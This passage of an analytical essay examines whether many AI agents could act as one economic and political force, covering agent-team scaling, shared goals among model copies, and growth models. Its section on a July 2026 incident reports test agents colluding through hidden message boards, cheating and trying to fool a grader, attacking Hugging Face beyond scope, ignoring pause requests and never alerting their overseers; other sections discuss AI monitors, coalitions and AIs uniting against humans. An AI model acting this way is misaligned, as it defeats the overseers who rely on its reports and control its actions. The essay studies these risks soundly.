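In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam concludes from such experiments that the main benefit of more agents is solving many problems sooner, and that the gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. He sees no sign yet that millions of copies of today's models could keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he would like more data.

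Speed alone could still make large teams valuable. Suppose a project would take one agent 1,000 days, and splitting it among 1,000 agents wastes 90% of their work. They would finish in ten days at ten times the cost. That would be very worthwhile for a company racing a competitor or a government at war, though not for a company trying to save money. Ord's exponent leaves out this benefit, so it probably understates the value of teams.

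### Agents have only begun to learn teamwork

The best reply to these results is that most AI models have had little or no training in working together. In August 2025, Epoch AI pointed out that multi-agent systems mostly relied on instructions that engineers wrote by hand. In Claude Research, for example, the instructions specified the agents' roles and how many others the lead agent should create. Epoch AI expected training to replace such instructions, as it had already replaced the prompts people once used to make models reason step by step.

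The Chinese company Moonshot has used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model to divide work among other agents. According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, this raised the model's score on a web-browsing benchmark from 60.6 to 78.4 and made it up to 4.5 times as fast. Doubleword is a vendor, and the comparison doesn't control for computing power, so the result is only modest evidence of better coordination.

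OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve goals together, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. In September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem in a few days. Its agents can now form their own teams and divide the work without a structure designed by people.

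Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, once thought people would need to organise groups of agents carefully, much as they would build a company. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he writes that he was wrong, and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do".

Training methods can make a large difference. In the competitive programming experiments, the researchers compared two ways of training a model for many rounds of checking and revising. At the largest budgets, the model scored about 0.61 with the better method and about 0.51 with the other. That difference is larger than the gap between revising and parallel attempts at 160,000 tokens, so results from untrained teams may be a poor guide to what trained ones could do.

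However, Noam Brown, who has led much of OpenAI's public discussion of multi-agent AI, called coordination between agents "a very difficult thing to train". According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researchers have found that agents in training easily settle into working independently, because that is simpler than dividing a task up well. Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination, and the rest to single agents that could work for longer. If he is right, the 10,000-agent result owes more to the competence of individual agents than it might appear to.

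Companies also still write a lot of rules for their agents. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, found that agents in its swarms let some files grow too large and avoided changing core code even when it needed to change. Cursor gave the agents a way to report oversized files, then blocked new changes to those files while another agent split them up. It also let agents break core code deliberately if they left a note explaining why, so that other agents whose work stopped functioning would find the note and adapt. Both problems resemble those of human bureaucracies and seem fixable, but somebody had to notice them first.

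The 10,000-agent result doesn't show how close OpenAI's models are to the threshold of 1, because we don't know how far one agent, or a hundred, would have got on the same problem. Imas and colleagues want developers to measure this by increasing the number of identical copies while keeping the computing power per copy constant. Until someone publishes such results for models trained to work in teams, Ord's range is the best available estimate, though it could already be out of date.

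## Whether instances would share goals

A hundred million copies of a model would count as a single party if they all shared the same goals, but copies can have different goals even though they have the same weights. Imas and colleagues nonetheless write that copies "execute a common objective", and Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, concludes that the parts of one AI would never betray the whole.

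### Why identical copies can disagree

Suppose the buyer and the seller of a house each hire an instance of the same model to negotiate. Both instances have the goal "get the best deal for my client", but "my client" refers to a different person for each, so one tries to get a low price and the other a high one. Philosophers call words like "my" indexical.

The goal "preserve myself" has the same problem, and it is also ambiguous. An AI that thinks of itself as one running session has a reason to compete with its copies for chips. An AI that thinks of itself as the weights might not mind being switched off, as long as other copies kept running. Training could produce either attitude without anyone intending it.

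A goal about the state of the world is different, because every copy that has it wants the same outcome.

| Goal | What each copy wants | When copies clash |
|---|---|---|
| Serve my user | Its own user's success | When their users' interests clash |
| Keep this session running | Chips for itself | When chips are scarce |
| Keep these weights running | At least one surviving copy | Rarely |
| Pass my test | A pass on its own test | When only some can pass |
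| End malaria | The same outcome as every other copy | Only over methods |

AI companies mostly train their models to help whoever is using them, which is the kind of goal in the top row. If this training works as intended, two copies with different users would have little reason to combine, even though they were trained the same way.

Copies can also diverge after training. Different companies give the same model different instructions. An instance that keeps notes for six months while working in a hospital's purchasing department will know and believe things that a fresh copy doesn't, which could affect what it tries to do. Further training changes the weights, and after enough of it, two models can no longer accurately be called copies. In 2025, Betley and co-authors trained models on examples of risky economic decisions, and the models then accurately described their own behaviour as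 risky.

### Four routes to acting together

Instances could act together because they share a goal about the world. This requires the least communication, since instances that had never exchanged a message would still work toward the same outcome. But training has to produce such a goal, and the goal has to survive any changes each owner later makes to the model.

The instances could also all obey one principal. Soldiers in an army want different things, but the army can act as a unit if they follow orders. This requires the instances to obey reliably and to be able to tell real orders from forged ones. It fails if someone steals the weights or impersonates the principal, or if the instances only pretend to obey.

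AIs with different goals could bargain. Suppose two equally strong groups of AIs could fight over some resources, and the fight would destroy 20% of the resources. Each group has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, so each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Any division that gives both groups more than 40% is better for both than fighting. Keeping the deal is difficult, because a group that doubles in size next year may want to renegotiate. Human states have the same problem. Copies of one model might find it easier to trust each other, since each has a fair idea of how the other makes decisions. But bargaining doesn't particularly favour alliances of AIs against people, since a group of AIs might get a better deal from a government that owns power stations than from another group of AIs.

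The last route requires neither a common goal nor an agreement. Suppose two instances each have 10 points, which they can keep or put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and they split it evenly. If both contribute everything, each ends up with 16 points. If neither contributes, each has 10. If only one contributes everything, it ends up with 8 and the other with 18.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 2 more points by keeping their points than by contributing them. If both players reason this way, both keep their points and each ends up with 10 instead of 16.

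An instance that is playing against its own copy might reason differently. The copy thinks the same way, so it will probably make the same choice, and 16 each is better than 10 each. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality" in the 1980s. If $p$ is the probability that the copy makes the same choice, the expected number of points is

$$\text{contribute: } 16p + 8(1-p) = 8 + 8p$$

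$$\text{keep: } 10p + 18(1-p) = 18 - 8p.$$

Contributing is better when $p$ is above 62.5%. This threshold rises with group size, because each player gets back less of its own contribution. With the same 60% growth, it is 75% for a group of four and about 81% for a group of a million.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one instance's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. Someone who thinks only the effects of a choice matter will still keep the points. Even if the reasoning is sound, $p$ may be too low. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one copy may contribute while another doesn't, and different instructions and memories would make them less alike. The two instances also need to be in similar positions, since an instance that will run for another year faces a different decision from one that is about to shut down.

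Where superrational cooperation did work, owners might not like it. The two instances negotiating over the house could each bargain less hard, whatever their clients wanted.

### How models treat their copies in experiments

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3 play the same game for 20 rounds, contributing anywhere from 0 to 10 points in each. They told some players only that they were facing "another AI agent", and told others that they were facing themselves. They also instructed players to prioritise the common good, instructed them to prioritise their own points, or gave them just the rules.

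In the first experiment, GPT-4o played Claude and Llama played Qwen3, even when the models were told they were playing themselves. When both players were told to be selfish, all four models gave more to a supposed copy, by an average of 2 to 3.3 points a round. When both were told to prioritise the common good, all four gave less, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. The average differences shrank to 1.3 points or less after the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models whom they were playing and stopped asking for their reasoning.

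The researchers then had four real instances of each model play together. Claude, told to prioritise the common good, gave up to about 2.5 points more when it knew the others were copies. A selfish Qwen3 also gave more, but a selfish Llama gave less. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference.

If the models had been reasoning superrationally, they should have contributed more under every instruction after learning that the others were copies, and kept contributing in the last round, when Llama consistently stopped. The researchers suspect that models took the other player's similar abilities into account, but this rarely appeared in their reasoning. The clearest result is that one line of instructions could determine whether a model treated its supposed copy better or worse than a stranger. These models are now old, and the points had no value to them.

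Better reasoning might make cooperation less likely. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models played a similar game but could also join an institution whose members could spend points to enforce cooperation. According to Long and Teplica, models trained to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often kept their points, while models without that training mostly cooperated.

Older experiments on how models judge each other's work have had mixed results. Long and Teplica cite a 2023 study by Liu and co-authors in which models that graded summaries favoured their own. In 2024, Panickssery and co-authors found that models could tell their own writing from that of humans and other models, and that the fine-tuned models that were better at this favoured their own writing more. But Davidson and co-authors found that no model they tested could consistently recognise its own writing. The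 models seemed to pick the best answer regardless of its source.

A model may prefer its own writing because it likes the style, without being loyal to its copies, just as a novelist might give high marks to a stranger who writes similar novels. In either case, an owner who uses one copy to check another's work can't count on an impartial review.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents acting together against their instructions happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The main sources are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI's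 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Most of the agents on the message board seem to have been stuck. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that its models had never solved. The agents soon got the answers by cheating, but they believed that the grading software would also check how they had found them. So they worked together on ways to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. In fact, OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

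Each agent started with an indexical goal, to pass its own test. Facing the same obstacle was enough to give them a common project, even though they shared no goal about the world and no principal had told them to work together.

Some agents went further and ran experiments that put their own tests at risk so that others could learn from the results. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents didn't free-ride and were often eager to help their "peers" even when it didn't help with their own tasks. The reasoning models in the points game behaved very differently.

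The sacrifices were sometimes smaller than they sound. According to METR, agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had little computing budget left, and told one of them that its own score was already beyond saving. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment backed out minutes before submitting its own answer because it judged the risk to its task too high. Other agents traded favours. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating helped. This explains much of the cooperation, but not the cases where agents knew they would gain nothing.

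Leaders also emerged among the agents. One agent, which nobody had given any authority, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns behind the incident. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that recognised the attack was out of scope but decided to continue, partly because its peers were doing it.

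The agents were far from united, however. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. At least one other agent refused to take part in the attack and called it malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on LessWrong.

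The incident is strong evidence that current models can form a large group with a common project without anyone asking them to, but much weaker evidence that they have a lasting common purpose. METR's investigation mostly covered one week, and most of the large projects were about passing a test. Some agents did start collecting access and passwords for the group's general use, which looks more like a long-term ambition. The agents on the message board were also an unusual sample, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and those with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat.

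But the tendency to cooperate may last even if no particular group does. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. OpenAI erased an earlier message board in early July without realising how important it was, but new ones appeared within days. The agent that started the main one did not know that another had appeared about five hours earlier. This suggests that the tendency was in the weights, so every new copy would have it, rather than in a plan that agents had to pass on.

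OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. If so, training AIs to coordinate better could also make them more likely to help each other against their owners' wishes.

### Whether AIs would keep each other in check

Many people hope that AIs with different owners or values would stop any one of them from taking over. Wu argues for this view in a dissertation on superintelligent AI. A leading AI would need a lead large and long enough to disable its rivals. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union and still didn't come to control the world. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody tested a bomb until 1945, and a delay like that gives rivals time to catch up using the same published science. Wu also argues that it usually takes less time to build the means to resist domination than the means to dominate, and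 that a leader's progress may slow as improvements get harder to find.

This is a student's work and its historical examples are brief, but its main point seems right, and the small gaps between the leading AI companies in late 2026 support it. The point is less reassuring if AI speeds up its own development, because a six-month lead might then be worth as much as a lead of several years was in 1945.

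Even if no single AI dominated, people could still lose control. In Wu's worst case, several AIs compete while ruling humanity. Wu thinks extinction would be less likely than under a single AI, since one of the competing AIs might protect people to deny its rivals an advantage.

Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs on every side would rather unite against humans. In Cold Takes, he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid doomed attacks on the government until they see a chance to win together. If he is right, years of peaceful rivalry between AIs would be little evidence that they would never unite.

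AIs whose goals differ from ours don't necessarily agree with each other. An AI that wanted to cover the Earth in solar panels and one that wanted to cover it in forests would both threaten human farming, but they would have to strike a deal before they could act as one side. Karnofsky's reply is therefore stronger if the AIs are copies of one model, come from very similar training or are good at bargaining than if they are just misaligned in different ways.

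Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has suggested that AIs could form coalitions to restrain any AI that seeks power. States have often restrained each other this way. Such a coalition needs members who expect the others to join in and who would rather stop the power-seeker than make a deal with it. A coalition strong enough to stop any AI could also be hard for anyone else to stop. Its members would need to cooperate well, as AIs would also need to do to take over.

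Owners can also use some instances to watch others. The Hugging Face incident shows why they can't rely on instances to volunteer information. According to Axios, only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents even considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the probability that nobody did would be

$$0.99^{1200} \approx \frac{1}{170{,}000}.$$

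So either the chance for each agent was far below 1%, or the agents' decisions were closely linked. Either possibility weakens the idea that a large conspiracy of AIs would probably include a whistleblower. Human conspiracies are often fragile because one unhappy member can expose them.

Instances that are told to watch other instances may do better. Some of the agents in OpenAI's tests were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR used the same model to search about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and thought. It found 96 records that agents had partly falsified but missed several others, mostly, according to METR, because what the agents had done was complex. This is encouraging, but these agents were trying to fool grading software rather than another AI reading their thoughts.

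Using a different company's model to monitor the instances should help, because it is less likely to share their blind spots or to favour them as its own kind, but this is largely untested. More than one OpenAI model took part in the July incident, so cooperation isn't limited to exact copies. The incident isn't evidence of whether models from different companies would protect each other.

### Governors and heirs

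The goals of AI instances matter for the comparison with empires because emperors depended on governors who had careers and families of their own. An instance that ran a large subsidiary could cause similar trouble if its goal was to make its own division succeed. But its owner could do things no emperor could, such as read the instance's records or replace it with a fresh copy every week. The fresh copy wouldn't know what the old one had learned about the job, though. An instance becomes more useful the longer it stays, but its aims may also drift further from those of other copies.

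AIs acting for themselves would also have a succession problem. An emperor's heir might have different plans, and so might a new AI model, since it has different weights. AI companies release new flagship models every few months. A population of AIs that wanted its goals to outlast the current model would have to make sure the next one shared them, which is the same alignment problem that human developers have yet to solve. Cotra worries that a hidden group of agents inside an AI company would try to do this by bringing newer models into the group and aligning them to its interests. AIs that didn't expect to succeed might have as much reason as people do to fear newer models.

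### What this means for who would dominate

If instances act for themselves, they can dominate only if enough of them share a goal about the world or can make a lasting deal. A deal would leave power divided among groups of AIs, perhaps like a federation, and could break down as some groups grew faster than others. If each instance mainly wanted to keep its own session running, the AIs might not form a common side.

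If the instances serve one owner, their obedience is enough to put that owner in charge. But if they are more loyal to each other than to the owner, as some agents seemed to be in July, the owner may have much less control than their formal authority suggests.

If the instances serve many rival owners, the danger is that they could still cooperate with each other. Thousands of competing companies use copies of the same few models, so a tendency in one model's weights to help other AIs would be present at every company using that model. The AIs could then start acting in their own interests without any change in who officially owned them.

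The 46 million digital workers estimated earlier for the five leading labs would act as one force only if models from five different companies worked together. OpenAI's share is about 13 million, and even for those to act as one force, they would need to agree far more than 1,200 agents did in July.

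## From added labour to a share of the world economy

The earlier estimate that 730 million average digital workers could reach 20% of world output assumed that each would produce $33,000 a year, as the average human worker does. But people produce that much with the help of buildings, vehicles and machines, whose owners take a share of the output. Employers also pay less for a kind of work as it becomes more plentiful. A production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from its inputs, can account for both.

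### Doubling the workforce

A standard version is

$$Y = K^{0.35} \times L^{0.65},$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (such as machines and buildings) and $L$ is labour. In a competitive market, the exponents are also the shares of income, so workers receive 65% and the owners of capital receive 35%.

If AI doubles the amount of labour while capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of $2^{0.65}$, or about 1.57. AI then does half the work, so it earns half of labour's 65% share, which is 32.5% of the larger output. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of digital workers, each as productive as an average person.

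| Digital workers | Rise in world output | Share earned by AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 4% | 4% |
| 600 million | 11% | 9% |
| 1.6 billion | 27% | 20% |
| 3.6 billion (as many as human workers) | 57% | 32.5% |
| 36 billion | 375% | 59% |

On this estimate, AI would need 1.6 billion digital workers to earn a 20% share, more than twice as many as on the simpler estimate. The 600 million that the world's chips might have supported in autumn 2026 would earn 9%, less than half the British Empire's share in 1913. With 3.6 billion, AI would earn about as large a share as Qing China produced in 1820.

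That comparison favours AI because it adds together every AI in the world. If the largest owner had a quarter of the chips, as Google did at the end of 2025, it would receive about 8% of world output and have to pay for chips and electricity out of that.

The extra workers would also lower everyone's pay at first, by about 22% if the workforce doubled. Investors would then have a reason to build more offices and machines for them. Once capital had doubled too, output would be twice its original level, pay per worker would be back where it started, and AI's share would still be 32.5%.

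The biggest problem with the formula is that it treats a digital worker and a bricklayer as interchangeable.

### Why more instances can earn less

A better model separates cognitive work, $C$, from physical work, $P$:

$$Y = \left(0.4\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 0.6\,P^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer kind limits output. The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are only illustrative. The quantity of each kind of work starts at 1, so output also starts at 1 and cognitive work earns 40% of it.

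Now suppose AI multiplies cognitive work by ten and physical work stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets become $-1$, so

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.4/10 + 0.6} = \frac{1}{0.64} \approx 1.56.$$

Output rises by 56%, but cognitive work's share falls to $0.04/0.64$, or about 6%. With an elasticity of 2, output rises about 3.5-fold and the share reaches 68%.

| Elasticity | Output | Share earned by cognitive work | AI's part of that share | Price of cognitive work, relative to before |
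|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 36% | 25% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 68% | 61% | 59% |

(AI does nine-tenths of the cognitive work in each row, so it earns nine-tenths of the share.)

A town with ten times as many architects but no more builders would have better designs and fewer mistakes, but not many more houses, and the architects would compete for the few clients who had found a builder. In the first row of the table, the amount of cognitive work rises tenfold but its price falls by a factor of 41, so total pay for it falls.

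With an elasticity of 0.5, AI's share of output peaks at about 13%, when AI does 1.3 times as much cognitive work as people do. Adding more instances after that shrinks the share, so AI could never pass the 20% threshold just by adding instances. With tenfold cognitive work, AI passes the threshold only if the elasticity is above about 0.73.

A single owner of all the AI would therefore have an incentive to run fewer instances. In the first row, switching off about four-fifths of them would nearly double the owner's income, before counting the savings on electricity. Rival owners would not have this incentive, because most of the benefit from one owner's cuts would go to the others.

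The economist William Baumol described a related effect, now known as Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy and slowly in another, the slow part tends to take up a growing share of spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that huge productivity gains helped shrink American farming to less than 1% of the country's output, because people didn't want much more food as it got cheaper. Intelligence's share of output could shrink in the same way.

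### Which case is realistic

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, built a more detailed model that divides the economy in the same way. They argue that AI can grow at the speed of computer science while physical capital and labour can't. If the two parts are complements (elasticity below 1), extra intelligence eventually adds almost nothing to output. In the example above, even infinite cognitive work would raise output by only 67%.

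Their model also allows people to change jobs. If displaced office workers move into physical jobs and raise the amount of physical work by half, output rises to 2.3 instead of 1.56, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026), wages in the model's baseline simulation first rise and then fall as automation spreads.

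Kording told Penn Today that intelligence and physical work are "not very substitutable", because people need physical things. This seems right, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement of the elasticity.

The history of computing offers a little evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, a researcher whose ideas have influenced many AI company leaders, estimated that doubling the world's computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15%. With an elasticity of 0.5, revenue would have fallen. A 15% rise fits an elasticity of about 1.25, or somewhat less if part of the rise came from general economic growth. But people also kept finding new uses for computers, so this doesn't show what would happen if the world had ten times as much of the same kinds of work.

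For the first few years after human-level AI arrives, an elasticity below 1 seems more realistic, because digital workers can't lay bricks, however many there are. After that, the outcome depends on whether AI can build and run machines that do physical work. If it can, the amount of physical work would no longer be fixed, and the plateau in Kording and Marinescu's model would keep rising.

### The case for very fast growth

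Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains why machines that could do all human work would change growth so much. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input. Since then it has been labour, because an economy can build more machines but can't manufacture workers. With human-level AI and capable robots, the production function becomes

$$Y = A \times F(K,\, L + M),$$

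where $A$ is the level of technology and $M$ is the amount of AI and robot labour. An economy can produce both $K$ and $M$, so no fixed input holds it back. Doubling both would eventually come close to doubling output, even if the number of people stayed the same.

Earnings could pay for much of this. If each chip ran 15 digital workers and each worker earned $33,000 a year, a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars would earn almost $500,000 a year. Its owner could spend the money on more chips, and would keep doing so until the price of the work fell or chip factories ran out of capacity.

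Robots could also pay for themselves quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that replaces workers on $50,000 a year. It works about five times as many hours as a person, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year. If it costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run, it would earn back its price in under six months. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone on $30 an hour, and it would earn back its price in six weeks. Both calculations assume much better robots than anyone sells now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of current general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". Both calculations also use today's wages, which would fall as robots became common.

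Binder also estimated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He used US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each one uses. He added robots and chips as products that every industry needs in place of workers. He then used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

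By one estimate, physical output could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. This is much faster than today's growth, mainly because an automated economy could reinvest far more of its output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building a second set of factories would be pointless without more people to work in them. If the automated economy reinvested only half of its output, it would still double every 20 months.

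Growth would start slowly. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes four years to double and another two to double again. In the meantime, AI could direct relatively unskilled workers. *The industrial explosion* estimates that this stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, after which robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year.

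The economy could also grow much larger before running out of energy. Shulman calculates that capturing 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide about a million watts per person. That is enough to run 50,000 AIs per person, if each uses only as much power as a human brain. He values their work at more than $50 billion a year per person at current wages. The energy estimate is useful, but the dollar estimate isn't, because nobody would pay $100 an hour for this work if everyone had 50,000 AIs.

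### What could slow it down

Cost disease is a good objection to huge growth in gross domestic product (GDP), which values output at market prices, but a weaker one to huge growth in physical production. Binder accepts that childcare and live singing might become very expensive compared with manufactured goods, but replies that this wouldn't stop anyone building more factories. So someone could own most of the world's steel and robots but receive a modest share of GDP. This matters for comparisons with empires because armies depend more on steel than on a high share of GDP.

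The number of robots is a more immediate limit. Robot production currently doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let robot joints move accurately, caps production of humanoid robots at about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Making many more robots of any kind would require new factories, which take time to build.

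If humanoid production doubled every three years, it would take almost 30 years to reach 10 million a year. Binder's model reaches tens of millions of robots a year within a few years. These figures probably differ mainly because today's robots can't do much, so few companies want them. If a robot could do most manual jobs, investors would have reason to spend far more on gear factories. But those factories would take time to build, so Epoch AI's limits look more reliable for the first few years than for the decade after.

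AI may also fail to learn some tasks. Binder points out that workers who lose their jobs to AI could do these. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This seems right as long as most people can do the remaining tasks. If those tasks needed rare skills, such as a surgeon's, production would run short of people much sooner.

The need for physical experiments would slow research into better factories and robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the physical side of research, such as laboratories and equipment, at about 30% of the total. If that side didn't grow at all, the thinking side would have to grow about 43% faster to keep research at the same pace. They consider this manageable, because AI labour is growing so quickly and could design much more informative experiments. The problem doesn't affect Binder's calculation, which assumes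 no new technology.

Regulation could stop growth in some places. Local bans on building have raised housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. Shulman replies that China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly, and that governments would be more willing to allow construction if it were much more profitable. Binder argues that any country that refused would fall behind those that allowed it. However, even a temporary ban could matter. If the countries that make advanced chips delayed automation by ten years, the rest of the world would find it hard to go ahead without them.

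### Growth at the speed of computing

Over a long enough period, output might grow at the same rate as computing capacity. This is the main result of *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), which studies an economy where AI could do any job with enough computing power.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, while literature and hospitality may be supplementary. As computing becomes abundant, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, though people might still do some of the supplementary work.

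In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work of one type, output becomes

$$Y = A\,(Q + \alpha H).$$

Here $Q$ is computing capacity, $H$ is the number of workers, $\alpha$ is the computing needed to do one person's work, and $A$ is the output per unit of computing. A worker saves $\alpha$ units of computing, so their wage is $A\alpha$, which stays the same as the economy grows. As $Q$ grows, computing's share of output, $Q/(Q + \alpha H)$, approaches 100%, and that income goes to whoever owns the computers.

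Shulman treats an H100 as roughly equal to one human brain. By that measure, the 40 million H100 equivalents in the world by autumn 2026 would do about 1% as much work as the human workforce. If the number of chips doubled every nine months, they would match the workforce in about five years, or in about two if each chip ran 15 digital workers. Restrepo's limit could therefore be close if human-level AI already existed and chip production could keep up its recent pace.

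Both conditions are doubtful, and the model makes an even larger assumption, that machinery and energy supply grow along with computing. Restrepo's $Q$ has to include the energy and machinery AI needs for physical work, so doubling the number of chips doesn't double $Q$ unless robots keep up. This assumption explains why AI's share rises towards 100% in Restrepo's model, while extra intelligence adds less and less in Kording and Marinescu's, where the physical side is held back.

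Restrepo argues that AI that did scientific research would make technology improve faster, but only as fast as the growth of computing allowed, and so doesn't predict an infinite explosion.

RAND, an American research organisation, has published more moderate estimates. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulated the years 2025 to 2045 many times with different assumptions. In one scenario AI could only assist people, and in the other it could fully replace workers and researchers. The economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the second scenario (median 2.6) and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045.

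An extra 3.8 points of growth a year for 20 years would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large as it would otherwise be, so a few simulations with explosive growth have probably pulled up the average. In some, the difference was several orders of magnitude. The results depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing could support and how much people invested in computing. Sytsma describes the estimates as an upper bound on the benefits because they assume that the AI is safe and that switching to it costs little. But growth could be faster than the estimates. Their average of 4–6% a year would double output in 12 to 18 years, while in Binder's calculation physical output doubles every year.

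### How a lead could widen

If two economies grow by the same percentage each year, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. If growth keeps accelerating, a small head start can become enormous. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a formula for the size of an economy,

$$E(t) = e^{(t+c)^n},$$

where $t$ is time, $c$ is the economy's head start and $n$ sets whether growth accelerates. The economy without a head start has $c = 0$. When $n = 1$, growth is steady, and the ratio between the two is

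$$\frac{e^{t+c}}{e^t} = e^c,$$

which never changes. When $n = 2$, growth accelerates, and the ratio is

$$\frac{e^{(t+c)^2}}{e^{t^2}} = e^{2ct + c^2},$$

which keeps getting larger.

| Time | Leader's advantage, steady growth, head start of 1 | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth, head start of 1 | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth, head start of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 1.01 times |
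| 1 | 2.7 times | 20 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 148 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 2.7 times | 60,000 times | 2.7 times |

The leader stays exactly one unit of time ahead, but because growth accelerates, the same lead in time becomes a larger economic lead. A unit could be a month or a decade, so the formula can't be used to predict when any of this would happen. It also leaves out trade and copying between the two economies.

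Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the comparison should be between trading blocs, because countries that trade grow together. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and every economy accelerated in the same way, a bloc of all the other countries would outgrow it. A country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

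Davidson uses a different formula for accelerating growth, $Y_0/(1 - kY_0t)$, in which an economy that starts larger grows faster. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units of output and the other with 40, and they don't trade. When the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only 2.5-fold, so the first bloc's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%. When the first has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

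Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would bring the US share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader most convincing. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made it easier for others to build similar systems. A leader could try to keep its discoveries secret, but to do so it would have to stop its own companies from selling valuable products abroad. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and he isn't sure it would happen or succeed.

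A leader could also run into physical limits and stop growing, which would give the others time to catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming unused resources first, especially in space. This goes far beyond what it would need to do to match a historical empire.

He also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then need more physical capital than everyone else combined, and the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Starting from $1 trillion, a company would need about nine doublings. If its monopoly lasted nine months, its capital would have to double every month, whereas Davidson expected it to double about once a year soon after human-level AI arrived. (He later said that even faster progress in AI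 software would make the monthly rate more plausible.)

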